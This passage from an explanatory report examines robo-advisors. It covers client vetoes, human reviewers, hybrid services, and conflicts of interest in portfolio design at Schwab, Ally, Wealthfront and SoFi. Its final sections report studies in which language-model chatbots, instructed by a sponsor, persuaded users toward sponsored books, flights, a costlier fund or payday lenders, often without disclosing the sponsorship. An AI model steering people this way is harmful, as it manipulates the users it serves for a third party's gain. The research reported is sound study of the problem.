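Good judgement by clients makes the veto valuable, especially with the worse software, where it turns a loss into a gain. But it doesn't affect the choice between advice and execution by default, because the two differ only in the 57% of cases where nobody exercises judgement. Whether clients judge perfectly or not at all, execution by default is worth £3.42 more than advice with the better software and £1.14 less with the worse. A firm choosing between them therefore needs to know how good the recommendations are when no client checks them.

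The veto also becomes harder to use well as the software improves. Compared with having no veto, it helps on average only if:

(share of bad recommendations stopped) / (share of good ones stopped) > *qG* / ((1 − *q*)*L*)

With software that is right 90% of the time, a veto adds value only if clients stop bad recommendations at more than three times the rate they stop good ones. At 99%, they have to stop bad ones at more than 33 times the rate. Real clients may fall far short of this, and Gaudeul and Giannetti note that people who can override an algorithm sometimes do so to their own detriment. If clients stopped 22% of good recommendations and only 12% of bad ones, for example, the veto would lower the value of the 90% software from £6.00 to £4.38.

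*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) directly tested people's judgement. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees, so one was certain to leave them with more money, but working out which took some arithmetic. Some participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote one of the funds, chosen at random.

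When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by 23.6 percentage points compared with people who had no advice. When it promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by 29.3 points, so having the final say did little to protect people from bad advice. Since the chatbot was equally likely to promote either fund, access to it lowered the share of correct choices by about three percentage points on average. The researchers had deliberately made the choice hard to check, and people would presumably resist bad advice better if the fees were easy to compare.

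The model leaves out several things that could make a veto more useful. It assumes clients accept or refuse each recommendation whole, although many people move only part of the way towards advice, which limits the damage from a large error. It also treats clients separately, but a software fault may affect thousands of accounts at once, and if a few clients notice it and complain, the firm may fix it for everyone. This helps the other clients only if the fault is found before their trades go through or the firm can reverse those trades.

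Rare, large losses also matter more than the success rate suggests. If the software is right 99% of the time but loses £1,000 in the other 1%, those losses average £10 per recommendation. Years of good results from a few accounts could easily fail to reveal this.

Routine rebalancing is the easiest decision to automate safely, because the trades are small and the client has already agreed to the target. But the French figures suggest that automating it gains very little. Inaction probably costs clients the most at the first investment, when a wrong recommendation can also put all of their money into an unsuitable portfolio.

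## What human advisers add to automated advice

Some companies bring in a person at the first investment, where a mistake can cost the client the most. At Vanguard's hybrid service in the mid-2010s, the software drew up a financial plan and chose a portfolio, but clients had to meet a human adviser before they could finish signing up. The adviser explained the plan and later helped with matters such as taxes and debts, while the software went on managing the portfolio. According to Brookings, a US research institute, companies offer human contact to attract people who don't trust an algorithm enough to rely on it alone.

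A person can also change or stop the advice itself. A bank can ask an employee to review and revise each recommendation before the customer sees it, and a provider's staff can stop the software for every client at once. An adviser who only explains a portfolio changes how the client responds to it, while a reviewer can also make the advice better or worse.

### What hybrid services cost

In *Robos That Come with a Human Touch*, Huang (2026) reviews hybrid services from Axos Invest, Betterment, Fidelity, J.P. Morgan, Merrill Edge, SoFi and Vanguard, and says they are gaining popularity over purely digital ones. But Schwab decided to close its hybrid service in late 2025.

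Services that combine software with access to human advisers vary in price. In 2025 Vanguard charged about 0.3% a year on accounts of at least $50,000. Fidelity charged 0.35% and offered calls with an adviser to clients with at least $25,000, and Betterment charged 0.65% on accounts of at least $100,000. A Betterment client with $100,000 therefore paid $650 a year, $400 more than the $250 charged for the software alone.

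In newer services, software does more of the adviser's work. Robinhood Strategies, an AI tool guided by human advisers, has 250,000 customers who pay an average of $250 a year, according to Fortune (2026). That comes to about $62 million a year, roughly eight times what UBS could have earned from the robo-advisor it closed. Clients have usually asked a person about holdings such as stock options, but a Robinhood product manager told Fortune that his company's service can advise someone whose wealth is mostly in them. He said older services put customers into one of about 20 baskets of funds.

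### Bankers with the final say over an AI

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested human review at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank was considering a new product that would let customers lend to individual borrowers. The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans to predict defaults from seven facts about each loan, such as its size, interest rate and the borrower's income. On loans outside the training data, its predictions were right 73% of the time.

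In September 2021, 27 of the bank's advisers each judged ten loans from a set of 24. For each loan, the adviser rated the risk and recommended for or against investing. The adviser then saw the AI's risk rating, which they were free to ignore, and gave a final answer. The researchers picked two of each adviser's recommendations at random and paid €10 for each correct one.

The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases and were on average three percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the advice. But with so few bankers, the results are consistent with anything from about eight points less accurate to two points more accurate.

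The researchers then chose ten loans to show to customers and used the bankers' most common final answer for each. The bankers and the AI were each right about seven of the ten loans, but they disagreed about two. The bankers therefore corrected one of the AI's three mistakes and reversed one of its seven correct recommendations. They were more than twice as likely to reverse a mistake as a correct recommendation, but there were more than twice as many correct recommendations to reverse. Clients who can veto the software's decisions face the same difficulty when it is usually right.

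For the second stage, research assistants recruited 137 customers in two branches in October and November 2021, and the researchers analysed the answers of 130. Each customer had €100 for each loan and chose whether to invest it, once before seeing any advice and once after. The researchers randomly assigned the customers to three groups. One group of 45 received the AI's advice and read that it came from an AI. Another 42 received the bankers' advice and read that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. The remaining 43 received the same advice as the second group but read that it came from a banker, with no mention of AI.

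On four of the loans, the AI and the bankers gave identical advice. Customers' final decisions matched that advice 68% of the time when they believed it came from an AI alone and 79% of the time when they believed a banker had worked with the AI. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 25) after adjusting for customers' first choices and differences in the advice.

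Customers who had heard only about a banker followed the advice about five percentage points more often than those who had heard about a banker and an AI, though the difference could be due to chance. If people had valued the combination of human and machine judgement, the second group should have followed the advice more often.

The banker's involvement raised agreement with the advice by 21 points for riskier loans and by 9 points for safer ones. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on a human when they are uncertain. The evidence is weak, because a rough calculation suggests that a difference this large between riskier and safer loans would arise by chance about one time in six.

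They also estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by 45%, but this figure makes the gain look larger than it is. It is based on the logarithm of the payoff plus one, a scale on which losing everything counts very heavily. If a default wipes out a €100 investment, avoiding a default in eight more cases out of a hundred would produce the whole 45% increase but add only about €8 to the average payoff.

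### Emotional trust and beliefs about accuracy

The bank's customers might have followed the banker because they expected better advice, or because they felt more comfortable with a person involved. Yang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in an online experiment in the summer of 2024. They recruited 100 German speakers and analysed the answers of 87. Everyone received the same advice on the same ten loans and read that the advice was right about 70% of the time. The only difference was that 44 people were told the advice came from an AI, and 43 were told it came from a banker working with an AI.

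People again followed the banker more often, by 71% to 65%, or about seven percentage points after adjustments. This is less than half the effect at the bank, though the difference between the two experiments could be due to chance. The participants were also younger, and ChatGPT had come out in between, so more of them may have been used to taking advice from software.

Participants' beliefs about accuracy did not explain the result. Before receiving any advice, they had guessed how often each kind of adviser would be right. Their guesses averaged close to 70% for the AI and were significantly lower for a banker without AI. Adjusting for these guesses barely changed the banker's effect.

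The researchers found some evidence that emotional trust, meaning how comfortable someone feels relying on an adviser, played a role. Among participants who had been unsure of their first decisions, a banker's involvement raised emotional trust, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more. This accounted for about four percentage points of extra agreement with the advice in the uncertain group and none among confident participants.

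Emotional trust is probably only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues tested five possible explanations on 87 people, and only emotional trust had a statistically significant result. They measured it with two questions asked after participants had made their decisions. Adjusting for it across all participants reduced the banker's effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

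In both experiments, people read about a banker but did not have to meet one. A customer who talks to an adviser for an hour might trust the advice much more, or might ask questions that expose a mistake.

### Better and worse advisers at Vanguard

Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, studied real relationships between clients and advisers, using data on about 50,000 clients of a large US hybrid service between 2014 and 2018. An earlier draft, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), identifies the service as Vanguard Personal Advisor Services. The clients were fairly old and wealthy, with an average age of 64 and about $758,000 in the service. According to Rossi's *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors* (2023), those with more than $500,000 had a dedicated adviser and the rest shared a pool of advisers.

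A scheduling system assigned new clients to advisers according to when both were free, without regard to the advisers' skill, and the company tried to even out workloads. Clients of different advisers were therefore similar at the start, with small differences in age, sex and years at Vanguard that did not affect the results. If clients had chosen their advisers, the most patient clients might all have picked the same ones and made those advisers look good at keeping clients.

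Greig and colleagues ranked advisers by how many of their clients stayed with the service and split them at the median. Counting a client's own departure in her adviser's rating would automatically link low-rated advisers to departing clients, so the researchers rated the adviser separately for each client, using only that adviser's other clients.

| Measure | Advisers with higher retention | Advisers with lower retention |
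|---|---|---|
| Clients still enrolled after one year | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Clients still enrolled after three years | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| Clients leaving per month, after a month of gains | 0.35% | 0.45% |
| Clients leaving per month, after a month of losses | 0.35% | 0.58% |
| Time in meetings per year | 133 minutes | 115 minutes |
| Client's time on the website per year | 401 minutes | 467 minutes |

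The difference after three years is about one client in 26. Advisers mattered most after losses, when departures rose by roughly 30% among clients of the less successful advisers and hardly at all among clients of the others.

The more successful advisers arranged more meetings in calm periods, while the others spent more time with clients after prices had dropped, apparently too late to change some clients' minds. Clients who left the less successful advisers were more likely to say they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the investment approach, while those who left the more successful advisers were more likely to mention cost or performance.

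Advisers had almost no effect on clients' portfolios or returns, as expected when software manages the money. It is unknown whether good advisers persuade clients to delegate more of their money. The theory in the 2023 draft includes the share of money that clients delegate, but the researchers could not see what clients held elsewhere. The 2025 model assumes that each client either delegates everything or leaves.

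This model separates two ways an adviser might keep a client, by making her more confident in the software or by making the service more pleasant to use. The client starts with an estimate, *m*, of how much more the software will earn her each month than she would earn herself. Her confidence in that estimate is worth *n* months of past results. When she sees the latest month's actual advantage, *r*, she changes her estimate to:

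*m* + (*r* − *m*) / (*n* + 1)

A confident client has a large *n*, so one bad month hardly changes her mind. Greig and colleagues estimate from the pattern of departures that clients of the better advisers began with confidence equivalent to about 235 months of results, compared with about 140 months for clients of the others. A disappointing month therefore moved the first group's estimate by 1/236 of the surprise and the second group's by 1/141.

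Confidence mattered much less than the pleasure of using the service. Clients valued the added pleasure of having a better adviser as much as an extra return of 0.3% a year, about the size of the fee. In total, a better adviser was worth 9.6% of a client's initial wealth, or roughly $73,000 on the average account, and at least 90% of this came from the service being more pleasant. The present value of the company's fees was also about 8% higher when clients had a better adviser.

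That is a very large benefit from 18 extra minutes of meetings a year, and the estimate assumes that clients stay because they enjoy the service. A client who stays because she finds it awkward to leave an adviser she knows would look the same in the model. Greig works at Vanguard, which, like any provider, gains from keeping clients whatever their reasons for staying.

Higher retention probably helped most of these clients, who held cheap, diversified portfolios and might otherwise have sold after a market fall. An adviser with the same skills could also keep clients in an expensive, poorly designed service. The study compares good advisers with less good ones, so it can't show how clients would have behaved without an adviser.

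### When staff stop the software

On June 24, 2016, the morning after the UK voted to leave the European Union, US share prices fell sharply. Betterment's staff suspended trading for about two and a half hours. The company said it was protecting clients from a volatile market, but critics objected that it had not warned its retail clients.

Rebalancing can easily wait until the afternoon, and a pause can save money because the gap between a fund's buying and selling prices often widens in a turbulent market. If the gap grows from 0.02% of the price to 0.5%, selling $10,000 of one fund and buying another would cost about $50 instead of $2.

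The halt also stopped clients who wanted to sell that morning. In an ordinary brokerage account they could have sold immediately, whether or not it was wise. Betterment overrode its clients as well as its software, when nobody could know whether prices would rise or fall by noon.

In February 2017, SEC staff advised robo-advisors to disclose the circumstances in which they might override the algorithm. Their example was a firm that halts trading or takes other temporary defensive measures when markets are under stress. Such disclosure would have answered the complaint about lack of warning, since a client could learn before signing up that she might be unable to trade at those times. The guidance leaves the firm to decide when an override is justified.

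When a software fault affects thousands of accounts, staff who can stop all trading at once can prevent further harm before anyone knows exactly what is wrong. Clients keep the portfolios they have in the meantime. Someone has to notice the fault first, though. The market fall in June 2016 was obvious, but an error that gives cautious clients slightly too many shares could go unnoticed for years.

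### What human oversight does to bad advice

The German results can be used to estimate how a human's involvement would affect customers if the advice were better or worse. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right and *f* the share that customers follow. Each customer either invests in a loan or doesn't, so rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision. If customers follow good and bad advice equally often, the share of correct decisions is:

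*fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)

The table uses the rates from the four loans with identical advice, 68.3% for the AI and 79.2% for the banker with AI.

| Recommendations that are right | Correct decisions, advice from AI | Correct decisions, advice from banker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 73% |
| 70% | 57% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 43% | 38% |

When the advice is right 70% of the time, as in the study, the banker's involvement adds four or five correct decisions per hundred. If the advice were right only 30% of the time and customers followed it just as readily, the banker's involvement would reduce correct decisions by the same number. Yang and colleagues didn't test bad advice, but they warn that involving a human could lead customers to rely on it too much. Customers might resist obvious mistakes better than this calculation assumes, though investors in other experiments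 were poor at telling good advice from bad.

The calculation also shows that a reviewer can make advice slightly less accurate and still help. If the bankers had lowered its accuracy from 70% to 63%, customers would have made about as many correct decisions as with the AI alone, because they followed the bankers more often. A company that tracked only customers' results might never discover that its reviewers were introducing mistakes.

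Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, partly to protect the public from harm. Whether a reviewer provides that protection depends on how many errors she catches and how many she adds. Companies could measure both by mixing known mistakes into the recommendations their staff review. They could also tell clients what the reviewer did, since "a banker worked with AI" could mean a thorough check or a quick glance.

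The bankers in Germany spent about ten minutes on ten loans, or one minute each. At that rate, reviewing each of Wealthfront's 618,466 discretionary accounts once would take about 10,300 hours, or a year's work for five or six people. A large provider could afford to review each client's first portfolio this way, and could probably afford several times as much review. Reviewing every later trade would cost far more, and most of those trades are too small for a mistake to do much harm.

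## Conflicts of interest in the design of the portfolio

A conflict of interest arises when the provider gains from a choice that may not be the best one for the client. A human broker faces one at each recommendation if one fund pays a higher commission than another. A robo-advisor's staff can make the self-interested choice once, when they design the portfolios, and the software then applies it to every client. A reviewer looking for mistakes can easily approve a portfolio that costs the client money, because it works exactly as the provider intended.

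### How a provider's revenue enters the portfolio

Holding cash is the least obvious way for a provider to earn money from a portfolio. A company that owns both a robo-advisor and a bank can deposit its clients' cash at the bank. The bank lends the money at a higher rate than it pays the clients and keeps the difference, called the spread. The more cash the portfolios hold, the more the company earns, even if it charges no advisory fee.

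Suppose a client puts $10,000 into a free account that holds 30% in cash, and the cash returns four percentage points a year less than the rest of the portfolio. The cash lowers her return by 1.2 percentage points (30% of four), or $120 in the first year. A typical robo-advisor's fee of 0.25% would have cost her $25, and a human adviser's fee of 1% would have cost $100. If the investments return 6% a year and the cash 2%, her $10,000 grows to about $25,500 in 20 years. If it were fully invested with a 0.25% fee, it would grow to about $30,600.

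A cash allocation can be worthwhile for the provider even when the spread is well below four points. If 30% of the account is in cash, a spread of 0.83 points on that cash earns as much as a 0.25% fee on the whole account.

For many clients, $120 overstates the harm, because cash is also safer than the investments it replaces. The client in the earlier examples, whose best portfolio is 50% stocks, would keep half her money in something safe anyway. If the cash replaces other safe assets, she loses only the difference in interest. If the bank pays one percentage point less than she could get elsewhere at the same risk, she loses 0.3% a year, or $30. A bolder client, with a risk aversion of 1.5, would do best with everything in stocks. She loses the same $30 in interest, plus the equivalent of about $27 because she has to take less risk than she wants. Under these assumptions, the free account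 costs $30 to $57, still more than the $25 fee.

A provider can also earn money from the funds it chooses. If it runs one of them, it receives part of the fund's annual charge on top of any advisory fee. Outside fund companies may also share revenue with firms that sell their funds. Default settings make either arrangement more profitable because so many clients keep them. A provider can offer a cheaper alternative on the same screen and still earn most of its money from the preselected option.

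An ordinary advisory fee also creates a conflict. An adviser who charges a percentage of the money in an account gains if the client moves her savings into it from her employer's retirement plan, even if the plan is cheaper. But the client can see the fee and compare it with another firm's.

None of these arrangements requires changing the optimiser. Staff can fix cash at 30% and have the software find the best mix for the other 70%. Anyone who tested the software would find its calculations correct.

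### Schwab's free service

Schwab launched Intelligent Portfolios in March 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory or hidden fees (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading 'No Hidden Fee' Ads*, 2022). The portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash, with the more conservative portfolios holding a larger share. Schwab earned about $46 million from the spread on this cash.

Schwab stated in its disclosures that it set the amount of cash by a disciplined method of building portfolios. But its internal analyses showed that the cash would make clients less money under most market conditions, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). The SEC charged three Schwab subsidiaries with failing to disclose this finding between March 2015 and November 2018. Without admitting wrongdoing, the subsidiaries agreed in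 June 2022 to pay harmed clients $187 million, about four times what Schwab had earned from the spread.

Schwab defended the arrangement as a choice for investors, who could avoid an advisory fee by letting the company hold some of their money in cash. It said that cash belongs in any sound portfolio and that it had never hidden earning revenue from its services.

The defence has some merit. With the one-point interest gap assumed above, holding 6% in cash would cost the bold client about $7 a year on $10,000, much less than a $25 fee. A cautious client with 29.4% in cash would lose about $29, slightly more than the fee. A wider interest gap would raise the cost for both. But clients could hardly compare these costs with a fee when the service was advertised as free.

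Investors had sued Schwab separately, arguing that it breached its duty to clients by putting too much of their money in cash. A federal judge in California dismissed that class action on June 7, 2022, six days before the SEC announced its settlement. The investors had challenged the portfolio itself and the SEC had challenged what Schwab told people about it, but neither case produced a ruling that 29.4% was too much cash.

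Charles Schwab now tells clients that it earns income from the cash and that the cash lowers performance "under certain market conditions", such as when riskier assets do better than cash. Riskier assets usually do better over long periods. The warning is accurate but much milder than the SEC's finding about "most market conditions", and it doesn't give the cost in dollars.

### Ally's default account

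Ally Invest, the investment arm of a US banking group, began offering a similar account in September 2019. It charged no advisory fee and kept 30% of every client's money in cash. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) describes how this cash produced revenue. An outside brokerage firm held the cash and deposited it at several banks, including Ally's own. The banks paid interest to the brokerage firm, which passed some of it to Ally's brokerage company as a rebate. Ally's bank also earned interest by lending out the deposits it received.

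Ally told clients that the cash was a buffer against risk. It considered several factors in choosing 30%, including the need to replace the fee it had given up, but it didn't adequately disclose that factor until August 2025, almost six years after launch. Until October 2022, Ally also said that it based its portfolio management on Modern Portfolio Theory, the source of mean-variance optimisation, but it used the theory only for the 70% in securities.

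For the first three years, Ally recommended this account by default to anyone opening a robo-advisor account. The company wanted it to attract beginners, who were probably the least likely to ask why it held 30% in cash.

Ally settled in March 2026 without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to send every affected client a copy of the order and to pay a $500,000 penalty, which goes to the US Treasury rather than to clients. Ally had 79,943 advisory clients in August 2025, so the penalty was about $6 per client, although some of them held other kinds of account. The SEC did not publish the size of the rebate, but a rebate of one percentage point on the cash would bring in $300,000 a year for every $100 million in such accounts.

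American Banker's *Ally to pay $500,000 after SEC finds robo-advisor infractions* reports that Ally has to correct its marketing but can leave the product as it is. Two law firms drew different lessons for other providers. Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors* stresses that an adviser owes clients the same duty when an algorithm delivers the decision. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* recommends that firms disclose or reduce conflicts in how they build portfolios, and consider challenging the SEC when its staff allege a conflict without showing that it is material.

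### Moving clients into the provider's own funds

Wealthfront had criticised its competitors for selling their own investment products (InvestmentNews, *Wealthfront creates in-house mutual fund to introduce risk parity strategy*, 2018). In February 2018, it launched its own mutual fund, run by one of its subsidiaries (Wealthfront, 2018). The fund followed a strategy called risk parity, which gives safer assets such as bonds a larger role than usual and uses derivatives to raise the expected return.

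The fund was for clients with at least $100,000 in a taxable account. Wealthfront put up to 20% of their money into it unless they declined, an example of execution by default. In its announcement, Wealthfront gave clients two weeks to opt out and told them that the fund charged 0.50% a year and that their average fund costs would rise by 0.08 percentage points.

On a $100,000 account with the full 20% in the fund, the fund's fee was $100 a year, on top of the advisory fee of about $250. The client's total fund costs rose by only about $80, because the new fund replaced others that had charged about $20. Wealthfront's profit from the change was less than $100, because some of the fee covered the fund's running costs. The fund also had to pay banks for the derivatives. InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront has courted controversy with risk-parity fund* puts that cost at 0.55 to 0.65 percentage points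 above a standard interest rate on the bond holdings.

Clients complained on social media. By mid-April Wealthfront (2018) had halved the fund's fee to 0.25%, saying that the fund had grown to nearly $500 million and could afford the cut. Andy Rachleff, the chief executive, admitted in Financial Planning's *Wealthfront cuts fees on risk parity fund after user backlash* that the reaction had surprised the company, which had expected clients to welcome a lower fee than competitors charged for the same strategy.

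Zweig reported in *When Your Investing Robot Has a Mind of Its Own* that the fund lost more than 9% between late January and mid-May while the software kept moving clients' money into it. Buying after a fall is often sensible, and a few months' results are weak evidence about a strategy. The fund's growth is more telling. Bloomberg reported that it had passed $860 million by the following year, despite the complaints and weak performance. Some clients may have liked the strategy, but a fund that starts with automatic transfers of clients' money can grow this large without many of them choosing it.

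SoFi, an online finance company, gave its robo-advisor clients less information. On April 12, 2019, it sold other companies' funds from about 20,000 client accounts and put the proceeds into two new ETFs from its parent company. According to the SEC (2021), the company had not told clients beforehand that it preferred its own funds, that it wanted to promote the SoFi brand, or that it planned to use their money to give the new ETFs a large investment on their second day of trading. Early investment helps new funds because investors are wary of small funds that rarely trade.

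SoFi had not considered that the sales would also create tax bills for many clients. For example, a client who had paid $8,000 for a fund that was now worth $10,000 had a taxable gain of $2,000 when it was sold. At a tax rate of 15%, she owed $300 that she could otherwise have postponed for years. SoFi settled in 2021 for $300,000, or about $15 per account, without admitting or denying the findings.

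According to JD Supra's *SEC Sanctions Robo Adviser*, the SEC treated the help SoFi gained with marketing and with its parent company's brand as a conflict of interest, even though this was not an immediate payment. A search for commissions or rebates would therefore miss some conflicts.

The authority to trade greatly increased the effect of this conflict on clients. SoFi moved all 20,000 accounts into its new funds in a day. If it had only recommended the funds, and clients had followed the recommendation as rarely as the advice-only group did in the British experiment, about 5,000 accounts would have moved, probably over several weeks.

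### When disclosure can work

Disclosure relies on a client reading about a conflict and considering it when she decides. A client of a discretionary robo-advisor makes one large decision, when she signs up, and the cash holding is then one detail among many. She never decides separately whether to lend 30% of her money to the provider's bank. If the provider discloses the conflict later, as Ally did, she has to notice the change and reconsider a decision she made years ago.

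Wealthfront gave its clients a separate choice about its new fund. It announced the fund's fee and a deadline for opting out, and enough people objected that the company halved the fee within eight weeks. Even clients who had never read the announcement benefited from the cut. Disclosure can therefore protect people who ignore it, if some clients, journalists or competitors read it and object.

Ally's clients could see the cash in their accounts from the start, but not why it was there or what it cost them. A statement such as "you paid no advisory fee this year, and we earned $60 from your cash" would explain both and let a client compare the cost with another company's fee. Providers could also let clients choose between paying a fee and holding the extra cash, and show the expected annual cost of each in dollars.

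A client could not tell exactly how much she had lost by holding cash, even from a clear statement. The loss depends on what she would have held instead, so the provider's earnings are only a rough guide to it.

### The SEC's attempt to go beyond disclosure

In July 2023 the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* proposed rules for technologies that "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast, or direct" investors' behaviour or results. Firms would have had to examine and test each such technology they used with investors and identify any conflicts of interest. If a conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investors', the firm would have had to eliminate it or neutralise its effect, and keep records showing how.

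The SEC's main argument was that biased software can reach all of a company's clients at once, while a biased human adviser can harm only the clients they have time to see. The SEC cited a law review article by Sophia Duffy and Steve Parrish, which says a firm's conflicts are arguably more harmful in a robo-advisor for this reason. SoFi's 20,000 accounts are a good example of this reach.

Under such a rule, Ally probably could not have kept its 30% in cash just by explaining it better. It would have needed to show that it would choose the same share without the rebate, or to pass the rebate on to clients. A firm could test whether such income affects its choices by having two teams design the portfolio, only one of which knows what each option earns the company.

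Critics objected mainly to the proposal's breadth. Mondaq's *Broker-Dealers and Advisers Beware* warned that the definitions could capture almost every communication with a client. The SEC's discussion gave critics grounds for concern, since its list of relevant technologies included lookup tables as well as machine learning, and a printed table matching ten risk scores to ten portfolios is a lookup table. The fund industry's trade body, ICI, also called the proposal broad and noted that it would impose nearly identical conflict standards on brokers and investment advisers, whose existing duties differ.

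The SEC's commissioners had approved the proposal three to two, along party lines. Uyeda (2023), who voted against it, objected partly to the procedure. He argued that a vague reference in a proposal does not give the public fair notice of what the final rule might contain.

The critics were probably right that the rule would have burdened harmless software. A company could have spent heavily on testing a retirement calculator that had no effect on its revenue. But the four cases involve only three decisions: how much cash to hold, whether to use the company's own funds, and which account to recommend by default. A rule limited to those decisions would have avoided much of the objection.

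The SEC never issued a narrower version. In June 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. It does not intend to issue final rules on any of them and would have to issue a new proposal if it decided to act, according to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group that had complained of broad and prescriptive burdens on the use of technology, welcomed the decision in 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The Ally case came nine months later and relied on the older law. The SEC objected to the missing disclosure but not to the cash itself.

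### Chatbots that favour a sponsor

With a language model, a provider can steer clients by tailoring the wording to each of them, as well as by choosing the product. Chatbot companies have begun to sell advertising. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026).

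In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how well such steering works. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models of the time. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing without influence would take a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column shows how accurate they were, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

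| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

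Placing sponsored books first had little effect, but persuasion nearly tripled their share compared with the search page. The warning and labels lowered that share by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a reduction of about 12 points, but even that would have left the sponsored share far above the search page's. This is discouraging for disclosure, because participants were warned before a single, simple decision, when a warning should work best.

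The persuasion did participants little harm. Sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, and people who had been persuaded were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. A sponsored fund, however, may charge more for the same investments, and the earlier experiment with two index funds showed that a chatbot can talk people into the more expensive one.

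Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with background instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the wide range suggests developers can do a good deal to reduce the problem.

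When a customer asked for a particular flight and the model suggested a sponsored alternative, the model did not disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stops. These conversations would therefore have passed a check for factual errors, just as a check of Ally's optimiser would have found nothing wrong with the 70% in securities.

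The models' recommendations did not seem to be aimed at revenue. Wu and colleagues varied the airline's commission between 1% and 20%, and the models responded less consistently to the commission than to what the extra cost meant for the customer. They mostly followed the company's hint, so the motive still came from the company. Telling the models to put the customer first did not reliably help. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, frequently in over 90% of cases. A provider that writes "act in the client's best interest" into its instructions would still need to test what the model does.

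Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten models with freely downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time when the customer asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. For the two OpenAI models, the same request reduced the rate from 53% to zero. The table had a far larger effect than the labels had on book buyers, probably because it puts the two prices side by side at the moment of choice.

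An investor could ask for a similar table of portfolios that shows every fee and the interest lost on cash. The table would help only if the chatbot had information about alternatives outside the provider's range. The models recommending flights were given both options, and the flights differed mainly in price. Some harmful recommendations also come with no alternative to compare. Payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, were the sponsors in trials where a user in financial trouble asked for help. The ten models promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs.

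These tests are also easy to get wrong. Maier and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers, and in their first attempt its output was cut off before it gave a verdict. They measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, when the earlier results implied about 65%. A company that made the same mistake while testing its own adviser could report in good faith that the adviser rarely made sponsored recommendations.

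Models can favour certain investments even when nobody pays for it. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that seven models consistently preferred particular products, including Apple and Microsoft shares, and that attempts to remove the bias did not eliminate it. If a provider's chatbot often recommends a certain fund, that alone can't show whether a sponsor influenced the recommendations. To find out, an investigator would need to run the same conversations with and without the provider's background instructions, which only the provider can supply.

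Ally's conflict was easier to find because every account of that type held the same 30% in cash. The flight models, by contrast, recommended the sponsored option to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Neither a client reading her own conversation nor an inspector reading only a handful could detect a difference like that.

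## Suitability, best interest and fiduciary duty

A client put in the wrong portfolio may be able to get compensation, but usually only if the company responsible owed her a legal duty and broke it. Suitability requires a recommendation or managed portfolio to fit the client's circumstances, aims and tolerance for risk. The US best interest standard also forbids brokers from putting their own interests first when they recommend investments to retail customers. US investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which is a duty of care and loyalty that covers the whole relationship.

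The differences are easiest to see with a single client. She is 62, has $100,000, and needs all of it in three years to pay off her mortgage. A service steers her into a portfolio with 80% in shares. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that shares return 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and safe assets return 2%. There is then roughly a one in four chance that she will have less than $100,000 when she needs the money, and a one in twelve chance that she will have lost more than a fifth of it. With 20% in shares, her chance of any loss would be about one in eleven, and she would almost certainly not lose a fifth.

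### The duty of US investment advisers

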